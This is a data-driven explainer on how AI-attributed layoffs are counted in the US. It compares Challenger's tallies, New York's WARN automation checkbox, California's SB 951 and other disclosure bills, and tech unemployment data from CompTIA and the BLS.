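In an earlier round of customer service layoffs, Atlassian denied that AI was simply replacing the staff and attributed the decision to improvements in its platform and tools, according to ITPro's *Atlassian denies AI is behind customer service job cuts*. Block's November notice used similar wording. If Challenger relies only on what employers say, it might put cuts like these under restructuring, even if AI made up a large part of the improved tools.

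Employers may also say less about AI and layoffs because they need the cooperation of the people whose work they hope to automate. A former Oracle strategist told the Financial Times that the company had pressured employees to use AI and that they were training their eventual replacement. Employees who believe this have little reason to help. At the software company IgniteTech, employees resisted a push to adopt AI so strongly that the chief executive, Eric Vaughan, replaced nearly 80% of the workforce. Most managers would presumably prefer to avoid such a conflict.

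Other jobs disappear without layoffs. The language-learning company Duolingo said it would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, thinks AI lets companies hire less than usual because their staff can do a little more. She also told the Financial Times that she did not find the big layoff announcements very credible. If she is right, Challenger's count overstates layoffs caused by AI and misses a larger effect on hiring.

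The balance between overcounting and undercounting may also change over time, because a company can boast about AI to investors in February and leave it out of a notice to staff in November.

### Share prices after AI-related cuts

If employers cite AI to please investors, share prices suggest that it often doesn't work. A Financial Times analysis, republished by The Irish Times, examined job-cut announcements from the year to August 2026 in which companies named AI as a factor. Share prices rose the next day after fewer than half of the announcements. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies trailed the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, by almost 10%.

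Investors did not reliably reward AI-related cuts. But share prices rise on about half of all days, so the next-day result is close to what might happen if the announcements made no difference. The 30-day result looks worse, but the companies may already have been in trouble. Many, including Atlassian, were software companies whose shares had fallen because investors feared competition from AI. Such companies might have trailed the index whatever they said about their layoffs. A better test would compare similar companies that cut similar numbers of jobs but gave different reasons.

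The analysis is also weak evidence of what executives hoped for. They had to decide before they knew how investors would react, and the successes were easy to remember. Block's shares jumped by almost 20% after it announced layoffs in February, although it raised its profit forecast the same day, so the layoffs may not explain the whole rise. An executive who saw that jump could easily have expected a similar one, even if most companies never got it.

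The results make it harder to attribute the continuing AI-related announcements to investor approval alone. Cappelli describes a similar episode from a few decades ago, when companies announced layoffs because the news raised their share prices, but never carried them out. The reaction faded once investors noticed. If citing AI no longer helps the share price, employers who do it only for that reason should eventually stop.

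### Whether a budget shift counts as a job lost to AI

Andy Challenger said companies are moving their budgets to AI "at the expense of jobs," which can happen even if AI does little of the work. "While it can't replace jobs completely, it is costing jobs," he said. He saw AI replacing jobs mainly in coding, while industries outside technology were still testing what it could do.

Whether that makes AI the cause depends on what alternative is considered. If Atlassian had not wanted to spend more on AI, some of the 1,600 people might have kept their jobs. In that sense AI caused their layoffs, and it makes little difference to them whether the money went to software that does their work or to other software. But Atlassian also chose to fund that spending by cutting its payroll. A company that closes an office to pay for a factory makes a similar choice, and few people would say that the factory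 had replaced the office workers.

Two employers can each cite AI for 1,000 cuts and have very different effects on employment. An employer that has replaced jobs with software has little reason to bring them back while the software works and costs less. One that cut jobs to pay for AI might hire again if it spends less on AI or earns more from it. Its AI spending also pays for other people's work, such as building data centers and developing AI systems.

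The table shows how the answer changes the number of cuts for March, assuming Challenger counted 11,000 cuts at Dell and all 1,600 at Atlassian under AI.

| What counts as a job lost to AI | March cuts | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Any cut that Challenger filed under AI | 15,341 | Nobody |
| Replacement, expectation or a budget shift, if the employer said so | up to 4,341 | Dell, which cited costs and reorganization |
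| Replacement or expectation only | up to 2,741 | Dell and Atlassian |

The assumption about Atlassian is less certain than the one about Dell. Atlassian's cuts were worldwide, and Challenger may not have counted any of them, since the company is Australian. In that case, the last row would also be up to 4,341. Some of the cuts may belong in that row anyway, because Cannon-Brookes acknowledged that AI changed the number of roles Atlassian needed in some areas.

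At most 1,600 of the cuts in the March figure are identifiable as budget shifts, while Dell accounts for about 11,000. Andy Challenger's explanation could apply to Dell, but Dell never said it was cutting staff to pay for AI.

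## What surveys and official layoff notices show about AI

In March 2025, New York began asking employers that file notice of large layoffs whether automation had contributed to them. More than 160 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and none said yes. From March 2025 to February 2026, Challenger counted about 67,000 job cuts nationwide for which employers cited AI.

### New York's question about automation

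New York asks employers about AI on its WARN notice. The federal notice must include basics such as the site and the number of workers, but not a reason for the layoffs. States can require more. California employers, for example, must also say whether they will arrange help for the workers and must describe the state's food assistance program.

Only some layoffs require a notice. The federal and California rules in the table come from *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI layoffs. The New York rules come from Gutstein and Uddin's *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (2025).

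| | Federal law | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Smaller layoffs that need notice | 50 to 499 people, if they are at least 33% of the site's staff | 50 or more people | 25 or more people, if they are at least 33% of the site's staff |
| Layoffs that need notice whatever the size of the site | 500 or more people | 50 or more people | 250 or more people |
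| Question about automation | None | Signed into law in September 2026 | Since March 2025 |

Even if every employer answered the question accurately, the state would miss some layoffs. For example, a layoff of 200 of the 1,000 people at a New York office falls below both of the state's thresholds.

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed asking employers to disclose whether layoffs were related to their use of AI, according to Maurer (2025) in *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*. The state's labor department chose a broader phrase, "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks that box then selects the technology, such as AI or robots, from a second menu, as *New York Is First State to Track AI-Related Layoffs* explains. Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) confirms that no other state had asked employers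 about this before.

An employer can tick the box without thinking automation was the main reason for the layoffs. The National Law Review describes the question as whether technology "contributed" to the layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin describe it as whether the job losses are "related" to technology, and they call the checkbox mandatory. But Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers get clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

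HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported no yes answers as of February 2026, and the National Law Review still found none when it looked at the first full year. In December, Giella also reported that no notice had cited AI, but gave no end date, so this may be the same first-year result.

Zero is surprisingly low because the question covers warehouse robots and self-service checkouts as well as AI. At least one of these probably contributed to a layoff somewhere among more than 160 companies.

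### What zero out of 160 can rule out

Suppose the companies were a random sample of employers making large layoffs, and all of them answered accurately. If automation had contributed to the layoffs at 5% of such employers, the chance that none of the 160 companies would answer yes would be about 1 in 3,700. At 2%, the chance would be about 4%. The result would be hard to reconcile with a share much above 2%.

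Employers cited AI for 4.5% of the job cuts Challenger counted in 2025. This is compatible with New York's figure, which is a share of companies rather than jobs. A few very large employers probably account for most AI-attributed cuts, so fewer than 2% of companies could easily account for 4.5% of the jobs cut. New York's companies are also not a random sample, because the state has many banks and relatively few big technology companies have their headquarters there.

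Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the companies that filed layoff notices in New York. All three had discussed adopting AI tools, HR Grapevine reported, but none ticked the box. There is no evidence that Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley went beyond discussing AI tools and blamed them for layoffs.

The Challenger report and New York's layoff notices may conflict on Amazon's job cuts. When Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025, a senior executive linked AI with the need for a leaner company, and Challenger apparently attributed those cuts to AI. It is unclear whether Amazon's New York notices covered the same round of layoffs. If they did, the same job losses probably count as AI-related in the Challenger report and as unrelated to automation in New York's records.

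### How both answers can be true

The National Law Review says New York's result could mean either that AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in the state or that it is and businesses are not reporting it. A third possibility is that employers are answering a different question from the one the public has in mind.

An employer that cuts staff to pay for AI, as Atlassian said it was doing, could truthfully leave the box blank, because no technology has automated the jobs. An employer that expects AI to take over the work in two years could reasonably do the same. Both could still tell investors that they cut jobs because of AI. Amazon's executive never claimed that AI had taken over the 14,000 jobs, so a blank box would not contradict her memo.

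The notice also covers one workplace, while a company's announcement usually covers its whole workforce. AI could be the reason for closing a support center in another state but not for the layoffs in Manhattan.

Chief executives can speak loosely to investors, who want to hear about the future, but a layoff notice goes to a government department, the people losing their jobs and often their union. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against ticking a box that nobody has defined, especially if leaving it blank carries little risk. That would explain why some companies left the box blank when they should have ticked it, but it is only a plausible guess about motives, and nobody appears to have audited the answers.

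A false answer would be easiest to show at a company like Salesforce, whose chief executive said that software was already doing the work. If such a company laid off support staff in New York and left the box blank, its notice would be very hard to reconcile with what its chief executive had said. Published reports on the New York notices do not identify such a case.

New York's result is therefore decent evidence that few employers are willing to tell a government that automation contributed to a layoff, but much weaker evidence that automation rarely contributes to layoffs.

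### What executives and managers report in surveys

Employers also answer questions about AI and jobs in surveys, outside the legal setting of an official layoff notice. Executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over the next three years, according to a working paper published in February 2026 by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organization. The Irish Times cites this forecast as a reason to doubt that sweeping job cuts are under way.

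The 0.7% figure implies more lost jobs than Challenger's count does. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, and 0.7% of them is about 1.1 million. Challenger counted 142,393 AI-attributed cuts from January to November 2026. Three years at that pace would be roughly 470,000 cuts, or 0.3% of the same workforce.

| | Jobs over three years | Share of US employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' forecast, applied to the whole US workforce | about 1,120,000 | 0.7% |
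| AI-attributed cuts at the pace of 2026 | about 470,000 | 0.3% |

The comparison is rough. The executives' forecast includes European companies, and applying it to everyone with a job extends it to government staff and the self-employed. Headcount can also fall without layoffs when companies don't replace people who leave, which Challenger mostly doesn't count, and any hiring that AI leads to makes the fall smaller. The executives may also be wrong about the next three years, as forecasts about a fast-changing technology often are. Still, the Challenger total is smaller than a 0.7% fall in employment would be, so it gives no more cause for alarm than the forecast does.

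A poll by the job-search site Resume.org points to a much larger role for AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the site surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in early 2026 and found that 55% of companies expected further layoffs that year, and that 44% of those named AI as a top driver. About 24% of all the companies therefore expected layoffs with AI as a top driver.

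The 24% is a share of companies, so one that plans to lay off three people counts as much as one that plans to lay off 3,000. The figure does not mean that AI would eliminate a quarter of jobs, or even that these companies would shrink. Nine in ten companies planned to hire in 2026, according to the title of Resume.org's report. A hiring manager may also know less than a chief executive about why the company is planning layoffs.

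In the poll, 59% of respondents said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". This is unusually direct evidence of a motive for AI washing, but it doesn't show that employers invented AI's role. A company might have several real reasons for a layoff, including AI, and mention AI first.

Challenger lists each job cut under a single reason, so a company that lays off 1,000 people for several reasons could add 1,000 to the AI total or nothing, depending on which reason it stresses.

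### Typical companies and very large ones

A survey can find that AI hardly changed employment at most companies in the same month that Challenger counts thousands of cuts attributed to AI, because those cuts can be concentrated at a few large companies. Suppose 99 companies have 100 employees each and one has 100,000. If the large company cuts 10% of its staff because of AI and the others cut nobody, 10,000 people lose their jobs, but 99 of the 100 companies have made no cuts.

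In this economy, 99% of companies report no effect, and the average company has shrunk by 0.1%. But 10,000 people have lost their jobs, about 9% of the workforce. To produce that 9% figure, a survey would have to weight each company by its number of employees and include the one company that cut jobs. A random sample of 20 companies would miss that company four times out of five.

Dell probably accounted for most of the job cuts attributed to AI in March 2026. A poll of 1,000 companies would count Dell as one response at most, and would more likely not include it at all.

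Surveys better show what is typical across companies, including small ones that never announce layoffs. They can also capture hiring that companies would otherwise have done. Challenger's count is better at capturing large, rare job cuts, but a few classification decisions can change its result. An average reduction of 0.7% could mean a small cut at almost every company or a large one at very few, which would feel very different to job seekers.

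### Laws that would make employers report AI job losses

Lawmakers have begun to look for something more reliable than press releases. These were the main US measures at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What employers report | Required link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's WARN form | In use since March 2025 | A ticked box and the name of the technology | Automation contributed to the layoffs |
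| Connecticut's CART Act | In force since October 2026 | Whether the layoffs in a WARN notice are connected to technology | A connection with AI or other technological change |
| California's SB 951 | Signed, not yet in force | Jobs lost, tasks automated and type of technology | AI or automation caused the layoffs "in whole or in substantial part" |
| New York's S8706-B | Passed in June 2026; awaiting the governor at last report | A yearly account of AI's effect on hiring and employment | None; all covered businesses report |
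| New York's S8928 | Introduced in January 2026 and sent to committee | Percentage of positions affected and the technology | AI or automation caused the losses in whole or in part |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both houses of Congress | AI-related layoffs | The job losses are AI-related |

California's law is the most detailed of those already passed. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) gives the text that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. If AI or another automated technology replaces or automates positions and is at least a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer's layoff notice must give the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks the technology will take over and the type of technology. The notice must also have the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top. The state will publish summaries every quarter.

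This definition is narrower than Challenger's AI category. It leaves out cuts made only to free up money for AI, since no technology replaces those positions. It probably includes cuts made in expectation of automation, because the employer has to list tasks that AI "will" automate. The quarterly totals could therefore separate cuts attributed to replacement by AI from cuts made to fund it, which Challenger's published tables cannot do. The totals would still combine work that AI already does with work it may never be able to do.

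Giella gives July 2027 as the start date for SB 951, apparently confusing it with SB 947, a separate law on automated firing decisions. SB 947 does start then, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026). SB 951 sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual rule.

### How California's bill became narrower

California lawmakers originally wanted to learn about more than layoffs. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an early draft of the bill required employers to give 90 days' notice before technology displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. It also required them to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI.

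That second requirement would have covered jobs that employers stop filling without announcing a cut, which are one of the biggest gaps in Challenger's count. Lawmakers removed it, and instead the state must report to the legislature by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, and may recommend a notice of this kind. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement in a July version that employers name the company that made or sold the technology.

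The hardest problem was deciding when AI had caused a layoff. By July, the bill applied only to layoffs "caused in whole" by AI or automation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, objected that this was nearly impossible to establish because employers usually have several overlapping reasons for a layoff. The committee agreed that technology would rarely be the only cause, and the bill's author accepted a change to "in whole or in substantial part".

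To support its objection, the association wrote that none of the more than 160 notices in New York attributed layoffs "solely" to AI. But New York asks employers only whether automation contributed to the layoffs. They declined to report even a partial role, so loosening the definition may not be enough to get more of them to report one.

The new wording also leaves employers to decide what counts as a "substantial part", because the law defines AI, layoff and several other terms but not that one. Suppose a company cuts 100 support jobs after a fall in sales, and its software lets it manage without 30 of them. In that position, one employer might reasonably report 30 jobs, another all 100 and another none.

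### Enforcement and the incentive to stay silent

Employers in California already risk a fine of up to $500 a day if they fail to notify state and local officials of a mass layoff. They can also owe workers up to 60 days of back pay. SB 951 does not change those penalties or the size of layoff that requires notice, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It is unclear whether the penalties would apply to an employer that filed on time but left out AI. To prove the omission, the state would have to show that AI was a substantial cause of the layoff, which is what it wants the employer to report.

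The Silicon Valley Leadership Group also complained that companies would face duties for AI-related layoffs that they would not face for other layoffs of the same size. Lawmakers dropped the heaviest of these duties, including a right for displaced workers to bid first on other jobs at the company. But an employer that names AI still has to disclose more than one that blames the economy, so a company unsure whether to cite AI would find it easier to leave it out.

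New York's S8706-B would partly avoid this problem by requiring every covered business to report, whether or not it had laid anyone off. The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* says the bill would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to publicly traded companies. They would report each year on employment, jobs displaced by AI, human oversight and data privacy. The state would then publish totals by industry, location and business size, so readers could see whether a few very large companies account for most of the losses.

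The Business Council opposes the bill and calls the report "intensive". Businesses that missed the deadline could face fines of up to $500 a day, although they would have 90 days after a warning to correct the violation, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. As with California's penalties, the fine is for failing to file and would do little to make the reports accurate.

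Both houses passed S8706-B in the end-of-session rush, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Hochul had not acted on it by 4 September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) appeared. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027, according to the National Law Review. A separate New York bill, S8928, would add AI disclosure to the state's WARN law, including the estimated percentage of positions affected, according to BillTrack50's summary. An estimate would be harder for employers to provide than a checked box, but more informative about layoffs with several causes.

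### The federal bill

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Under the bill, according to Giella, both companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI, and the department would publish the combined data. Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, also wants data on hiring and retraining. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

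National coverage would matter a lot for cases like that of Dell, which is based in Texas. New York's and California's notices would cover only large layoffs at its sites in those two states. They would not record a worldwide fall in headcount, or how much of it came from people leaving by choice. Under a federal law, Dell would have to decide whether its US layoffs were AI-related, and Challenger would no longer have to infer this from the company's annual report.

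For now, lawmakers rely heavily on Challenger's count. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited it as showing that AI "was responsible for" 54,836 announced layoffs in 2025, treating employers' stated reasons as established causes. A coalition of labor groups supporting the bill cited the same count and listed UPS and Dell among the companies that had announced AI-related job cuts that year.

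In May 2026, Newsom also ordered California's employment department to build a public dashboard of AI's effects on employment by industry, using unemployment insurance data rather than employers' explanations. These data can show whether more people are losing work in industries that use a lot of AI, but not why any particular worker was laid off.

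## Announced cuts and unemployment among tech workers

Unemployment among US tech workers fell from 3.9% in March 2026 to 2.8% in July, although AI was the leading stated reason for job cuts in each of those months. The rate covers people in tech occupations, such as software developers and network engineers, whatever industry they work in. It can fall while employers are announcing cuts because many announced cuts never appear in the unemployment figures, and others appear months later.

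### From an announcement to the unemployment rate

Suppose a software company announces 1,000 job cuts. Some of the positions may be abroad or already vacant, and others may disappear as people retire or resign. The rest are layoffs, for which a large employer generally has to give 60 days' notice. People working out their notice still count as employed, even if the company has told them to stay at home on full pay. Those who go straight into another job are not counted as unemployed either.

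Laid-off workers can count as unemployed while receiving severance pay. But the pay can also let them take a few months off, and people who aren't looking for work are left out of the unemployment rate because they aren't in the labor force. The government's separate payroll figures count people as employed while they receive regular severance pay, so a layoff can take longer to show up there.

The unemployment rate counts people without jobs who are looking for work, whether or not they claim unemployment benefits, including those whose benefits have run out.

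Other people are not counted as unemployed after their last day at work. A laid-off programmer who does one hour of paid freelance work in the survey week counts as employed. Some people retire or go back to college. Foreign workers on H-1B visas, who hold many American tech jobs, generally have 60 days to find a new employer or another legal basis for staying, and those who leave the country are no longer included in the figures.

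CompTIA's *Tech Jobs Report* (2026) also lists furloughed workers among the people the unemployment rate misses, because they may not be looking for work. That seems to be a mistake, since the official definition exempts people awaiting recall from the job-search requirement.

The tech unemployment rate leaves out more people because the government classifies the unemployed by their occupation in their last job. The rate includes a programmer laid off by a bank but not an accountant laid off by Dell. A programmer who takes a job in a shop and then loses it counts as an unemployed shop worker. The rate also leaves out computer science graduates looking for their first job.

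### CompTIA's figures for March and April

CompTIA sells training and certifications to IT workers and publishes a monthly analysis of the official jobs data. *Uncertainty and caution apparent in new tech employment data* (2026), its analysis for March, puts unemployment in tech occupations at 3.9%. CIO Dive noted that the rate was below the national 4.3% but up from 3.1% a year earlier. Employment in tech occupations fell by 118,000 over the month. Employment at tech companies fell by about 15,000, including 13,200 in IT services and custom software.

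Employers were also advertising more tech jobs, with more than 537,000 postings open in March, up 9.7% from February. That total includes postings still open from earlier months, so the 9.7% increase does not measure growth in new postings, which numbered 254,000.

In April 2026, however, CompTIA's *New tech job postings hit three-year high* reports that employment in tech occupations rose by 260,000 and unemployment fell to 3.5%. The rate had risen from 3.1% to 3.5% in April 2025, according to IT Brew's *April jobs numbers show tech unemployment showing signs of the times* (2025). Tech unemployment was therefore 0.8 points higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, but in April it was the same as a year earlier.

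A gain of 260,000 seems implausibly large, since the whole US economy added only 115,000 jobs that month. Tech occupations can add more workers than the whole economy if people move into them from other work. But the fall in the tech unemployment rate from 3.9% to 3.5% accounts for only about 15,000 of the increase, so the other 245,000 or so would have had to come from other occupations or from outside the labor force within a month.

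### The two surveys behind the figures

The figure of 15,000 lost tech industry jobs comes from a government survey of employers, who report how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The figure covers everyone at a tech company, including sales staff and receptionists.

The unemployment rate and the changes in tech occupations come from a household survey that asks people about their work. Payroll records can't provide the rate because they don't show who is unemployed. However, the survey's sample contains few tech workers.

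By a rough calculation, the changes in tech employment and unemployment reflect very few survey respondents. The survey covers about 60,000 households, which might include 50,000 people who are working or looking for work, out of about 167 million nationwide. Each respondent therefore represents roughly 3,300 people, and about 1,700 respondents would be in tech occupations. On that basis, the loss of 118,000 jobs in March corresponds to about 35 respondents, and the fall in unemployment from 3.9% to 3.5% to about seven.

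In a simple random sample of 1,700 people, a rate of 3.9% would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points at the 90% confidence level, so even the rise from 3.1% to 3.9% over the year could be due to chance. The real survey is more complicated, and it interviews many of the same households again, which makes its estimates of change somewhat more reliable than this calculation suggests.

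Earlier months show similar swings. CompTIA's *Tech hiring intent remains stable at 203,000 new job listings* reports a loss of 214,000 tech jobs in April 2025. CompTIA's *New workers added by tech companies and adjacent employers* reports a gain of 483,000 in October, apparently of 2023. It cautions that such figures "will fluctuate" but tend to average out, and CompTIA advises readers to look at longer periods.

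CompTIA's tech unemployment rate is not seasonally adjusted, while the headline national rate of 4.3% is, so the gap between them in a single month is only approximate.

The employer survey is steadier, though its first estimates also change. CompTIA's *Modest job growth, signs of future hiring intent* (2026) reported 5,900 new jobs in IT services and custom software in February. A month later, the estimate for February had risen to 7,100.

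### Why some outlets reported 3.8% for April

Some outlets reported that tech unemployment rose to 3.8% in April, while CompTIA reported that it fell to 3.5%. *Tech Trembles as AI Integration Drives Unemployment Higher* (2026) took the 3.8% figure from the consulting firm Janco Associates, which had calculated 3.6% for March. According to a press report quoted on Slashdot, Janco also uses Labor Department data.

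The two firms probably count different occupations as tech jobs. The household survey includes so few tech workers that adding or dropping a few job titles could turn a fall into a rise. Janco's figures are another reason not to read much into one month, though they don't prove that CompTIA's are wrong.

*Tech Trembles* also reports that the IT sector lost 13,000 jobs in April. That number is for the information sector, an official industry group that includes film studios and telephone companies as well as software publishers. CompTIA estimated that the tech industry lost about 6,300 jobs.

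### Why the March figures do not match

ERP Today's *US Tech Sector Lost Jobs in March, AI Enters Layoff Calculations* (2026) reports that the tech industry lost 15,000 jobs in March, and that Challenger counted 18,720 technology cuts and 15,341 cuts attributed to AI. The similarity between the number of lost tech jobs and the number of AI-attributed cuts is a coincidence. The article rightly calls the technology cuts and the lost jobs "related but not interchangeable".

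| | Technology cuts | AI-attributed cuts | Lost tech industry jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| March figure | 18,720 | 15,341 | 15,000 |
| Published by | Challenger | Challenger | CompTIA |
| Employers | Technology companies | Any industry | Tech industry |
| Location of the jobs | Possibly worldwide | Possibly worldwide | United States |
| Timing | When the cut became public | When the cut became public | Mid-February to mid-March |
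| New hires subtracted | No | No | Yes |

Dell's cuts probably appear in both of Challenger's figures, but they can explain almost none of the change in US payrolls between mid-February and mid-March, because they were worldwide and complete by the end of January.

Oracle's layoffs on 31 March came more than two weeks after the date the employer survey is centered on, so they could not appear in the payroll figures before April.

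Many tech workers have jobs outside technology companies. Nike announced about 1,400 job cuts in April, mostly in its technology department. Any laid-off programmers who became unemployed would raise the tech unemployment rate, but neither Challenger's technology total nor CompTIA's tech industry figure should include them.

The 15,000 is also a net figure. If tech companies had laid off 40,000 people and hired 25,000, it would be exactly the same.

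### How large the cuts are

US employers laid off or discharged 1,867,000 people in March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 15,341 AI-attributed cuts would have made up 0.8% of that total if all of them had been US layoffs that month. Without Dell, the share would have been about 0.2%.

The share has stayed small in other months. The April total is from tEDmag's *US Job Openings Increase in April* (2026), the June total from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the October total from Carter (2026) in *Job Market*.

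| Month in 2026 | Layoffs and discharges | AI-attributed cuts | AI cuts as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,867,000 | 15,341 | 0.8% |
| April | 1.7 million | 21,490 | 1.3% |
| June | 1.8 million | 14,029 | 0.8% |
| October | 1,567,000 | 1,265 | 0.1% |

These percentages may slightly understate the cuts' importance, because much of the official total is ordinary turnover that new hiring normally offsets. US employment grew by an average of only 76,000 jobs a month from January to April. An extra 15,000 layoffs a month, with no extra hiring to match, would noticeably slow that growth.

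If each of the 18,720 technology cuts had put an American tech worker out of work at the same moment, the tech unemployment rate would have risen by about 0.3 points, from 3.9% to 4.2%, and stayed below the national rate. The increase is about the same with either of two CompTIA estimates of the number of people in tech occupations. Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026) gives 5.9 million for May, while HRTech Cube's *CompTIA* (2026) gives 6.6 million for January. The monthly changes CompTIA reported can't account for the drop, so it may have changed its definition.

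The real effect must have been much smaller. Excluding Dell alone lowers the maximum to just over 0.1 points, and many of the remaining cuts were probably in sales, administration and other non-technical jobs.

The official data show more layoffs at very large workplaces, where some of the cuts Challenger counts would happen. Private workplaces with at least 5,000 employees laid off or discharged 42,000 people in March, up from 18,000 in February and 26,000 a year before. The Bureau lists this among the month's real increases, but it doesn't break the number down by industry or show why the employers let people go.

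### Layoffs and job losses in the information sector

The information sector shows the most strain. Its layoff rate, the share of employees laid off or discharged in a month, rose from 1.3% in March 2025 to 2.4% in March 2026. The rate for all employers was 1.2%.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, said the sector's increase was the largest of any and "nearly five times the US average" increase. The sector's layoff rate was twice the average.

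The rate's 0.5-point rise from February to March is not convincing on its own. It needed to be 0.7 points to be statistically significant at the 90% level, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026). But the increase over the year was 1.1 points, which would pass a similar test, and the rate had already risen from 1.5% in December to 1.8% in January and 1.9% in February.

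The March rate is preliminary, however. In early April, CIO Dive gave the February rate as 2.4%, not 1.9%. Either that was an error or the Bureau later revised its first estimate down by half a point. If the Bureau did revise it, the March rate could be revised in the same way.

Other movements in and out of the sector's jobs make the picture less bleak.

| Information sector | March 2025 | March 2026 |
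|---|---|---|
| Layoffs and discharges | 36,000 | 66,000 |
| Quits | 39,000 | 32,000 |
| Retirements, transfers and other departures | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Hires | 77,000 | 95,000 |
| Hires minus all departures | −6,000 | −6,000 |
| Job openings at the end of the month | 115,000 | 81,000 |

Layoffs nearly doubled, but the sector's net job loss was the same in both months because employers hired more people and fewer workers left by choice. This was still worse for workers, since more of them lost their jobs involuntarily and openings had fallen by 30%.

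The film industry may explain part of it. Film crews often work on short-term jobs, so a busier period of production could raise both hires and layoffs even if software companies were not in trouble. The published table does not separate film from software.

Payrolls show a longer decline. The sector lost 13,000 jobs in April, its sixteenth monthly loss in a row, leaving employment at its lowest since March 2021, according to *The job market is healing for everyone—except in the office* (Roytburg, 2026). Film and sound recording lost 6,000 of those jobs, telecoms about 3,000, and the group that includes cloud and data infrastructure about 4,000.

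AI may have contributed, but the timing suggests that it was not the only cause. The sixteen months of losses began in January 2025, when employers cited AI for almost no job cuts.

The sector does not represent the tech industry well. In CompTIA's June tables, telecoms, cloud services and other information services make up about a quarter of tech industry jobs. More than half are in IT services and custom software, which official statistics put under professional and business services. The layoff rate in that category also reached 2.4% in March, up from 1.7%, but the category includes temporary staffing agencies and law firms.

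### Tech unemployment through the rest of 2026

Indeed Hiring Lab thought in May that recent layoff announcements had not yet fully appeared in the data, and that the April and May data might confirm the trend. Tech unemployment fell instead. The figures for June and July come from CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* (2026), a Chinese trade report on CompTIA's analysis, and the figures for November 2025 come from CompTIA's *Latest employment data reflects drag on tech hiring*.

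| Month | Tech unemployment | Change in tech occupations | Change in tech industry jobs | AI-attributed cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.0% | −134,000 | −6,900 | 6,280 |
| January 2026 | 3.6% | little change | −20,200 | 7,624 |
| March 2026 | 3.9% | −118,000 | −15,000 | 15,341 |
| April 2026 | 3.5% | +260,000 | −6,300 | 21,490 |
| May 2026 | 3.1% | +69,000 | +6,700 | 38,579 |
| June 2026 | 2.9% | — | — | 14,029 |
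| July 2026 | 2.8% | −26,000 | +3,700 | 10,970 |

The unemployment rate among tech workers was already 4.0% in November 2025, before AI had been the top stated reason for job cuts in any month. It fell to 3.1% in May 2026, when AI-attributed cuts reached their record. Sampling noise is less likely to explain four consecutive declines than one, although part of the decline could be seasonal.

Technology companies announced about 149,000 cuts from January to July, but the unemployment rate among American tech workers fell by 0.8 points between those months. If every cut had left an American tech worker unemployed, and nothing else had changed, the rate would have risen by more than two points. Unless other tech workers were leaving unemployment in similar numbers, many of the cuts must have fallen on people who were abroad, held non-technical jobs, soon found work or stopped looking for it.

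Channel Dive (2026) described the same contrast in May. In the week that CompTIA reported the most new tech job postings in three years, the network company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced layoffs that they linked to AI. Seth Robinson, who leads CompTIA's industry research, said that the large technology companies still employed more people than in 2020 and 2021, and that some reduction had been inevitable after so much hiring.

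The unemployment rate among tech workers can fall when people give up on tech work. CBINEWS took the July figures as a sign that displaced tech workers were finding new jobs fairly quickly. But employment in tech occupations fell by 26,000 that month, and the number of unemployed tech workers fell by roughly 7,000. Unless these changes were noise, about 33,000 people left the tech labor force. Some may have found good jobs in other occupations, while others may have taken worse ones or stopped looking.

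Since then, growth seems to have come mainly from outside the technology companies. CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026) describes this split in August, and its *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026) describes a similar one in November. A bank or hospital that hires a programmer adds to tech employment even while software companies cut staff.

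Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that hiring and layoff rates in the wider economy also held steady in October. Finance and professional services, which employ many tech workers, led that month's job openings.

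## Studies of AI's effect on hiring and employment

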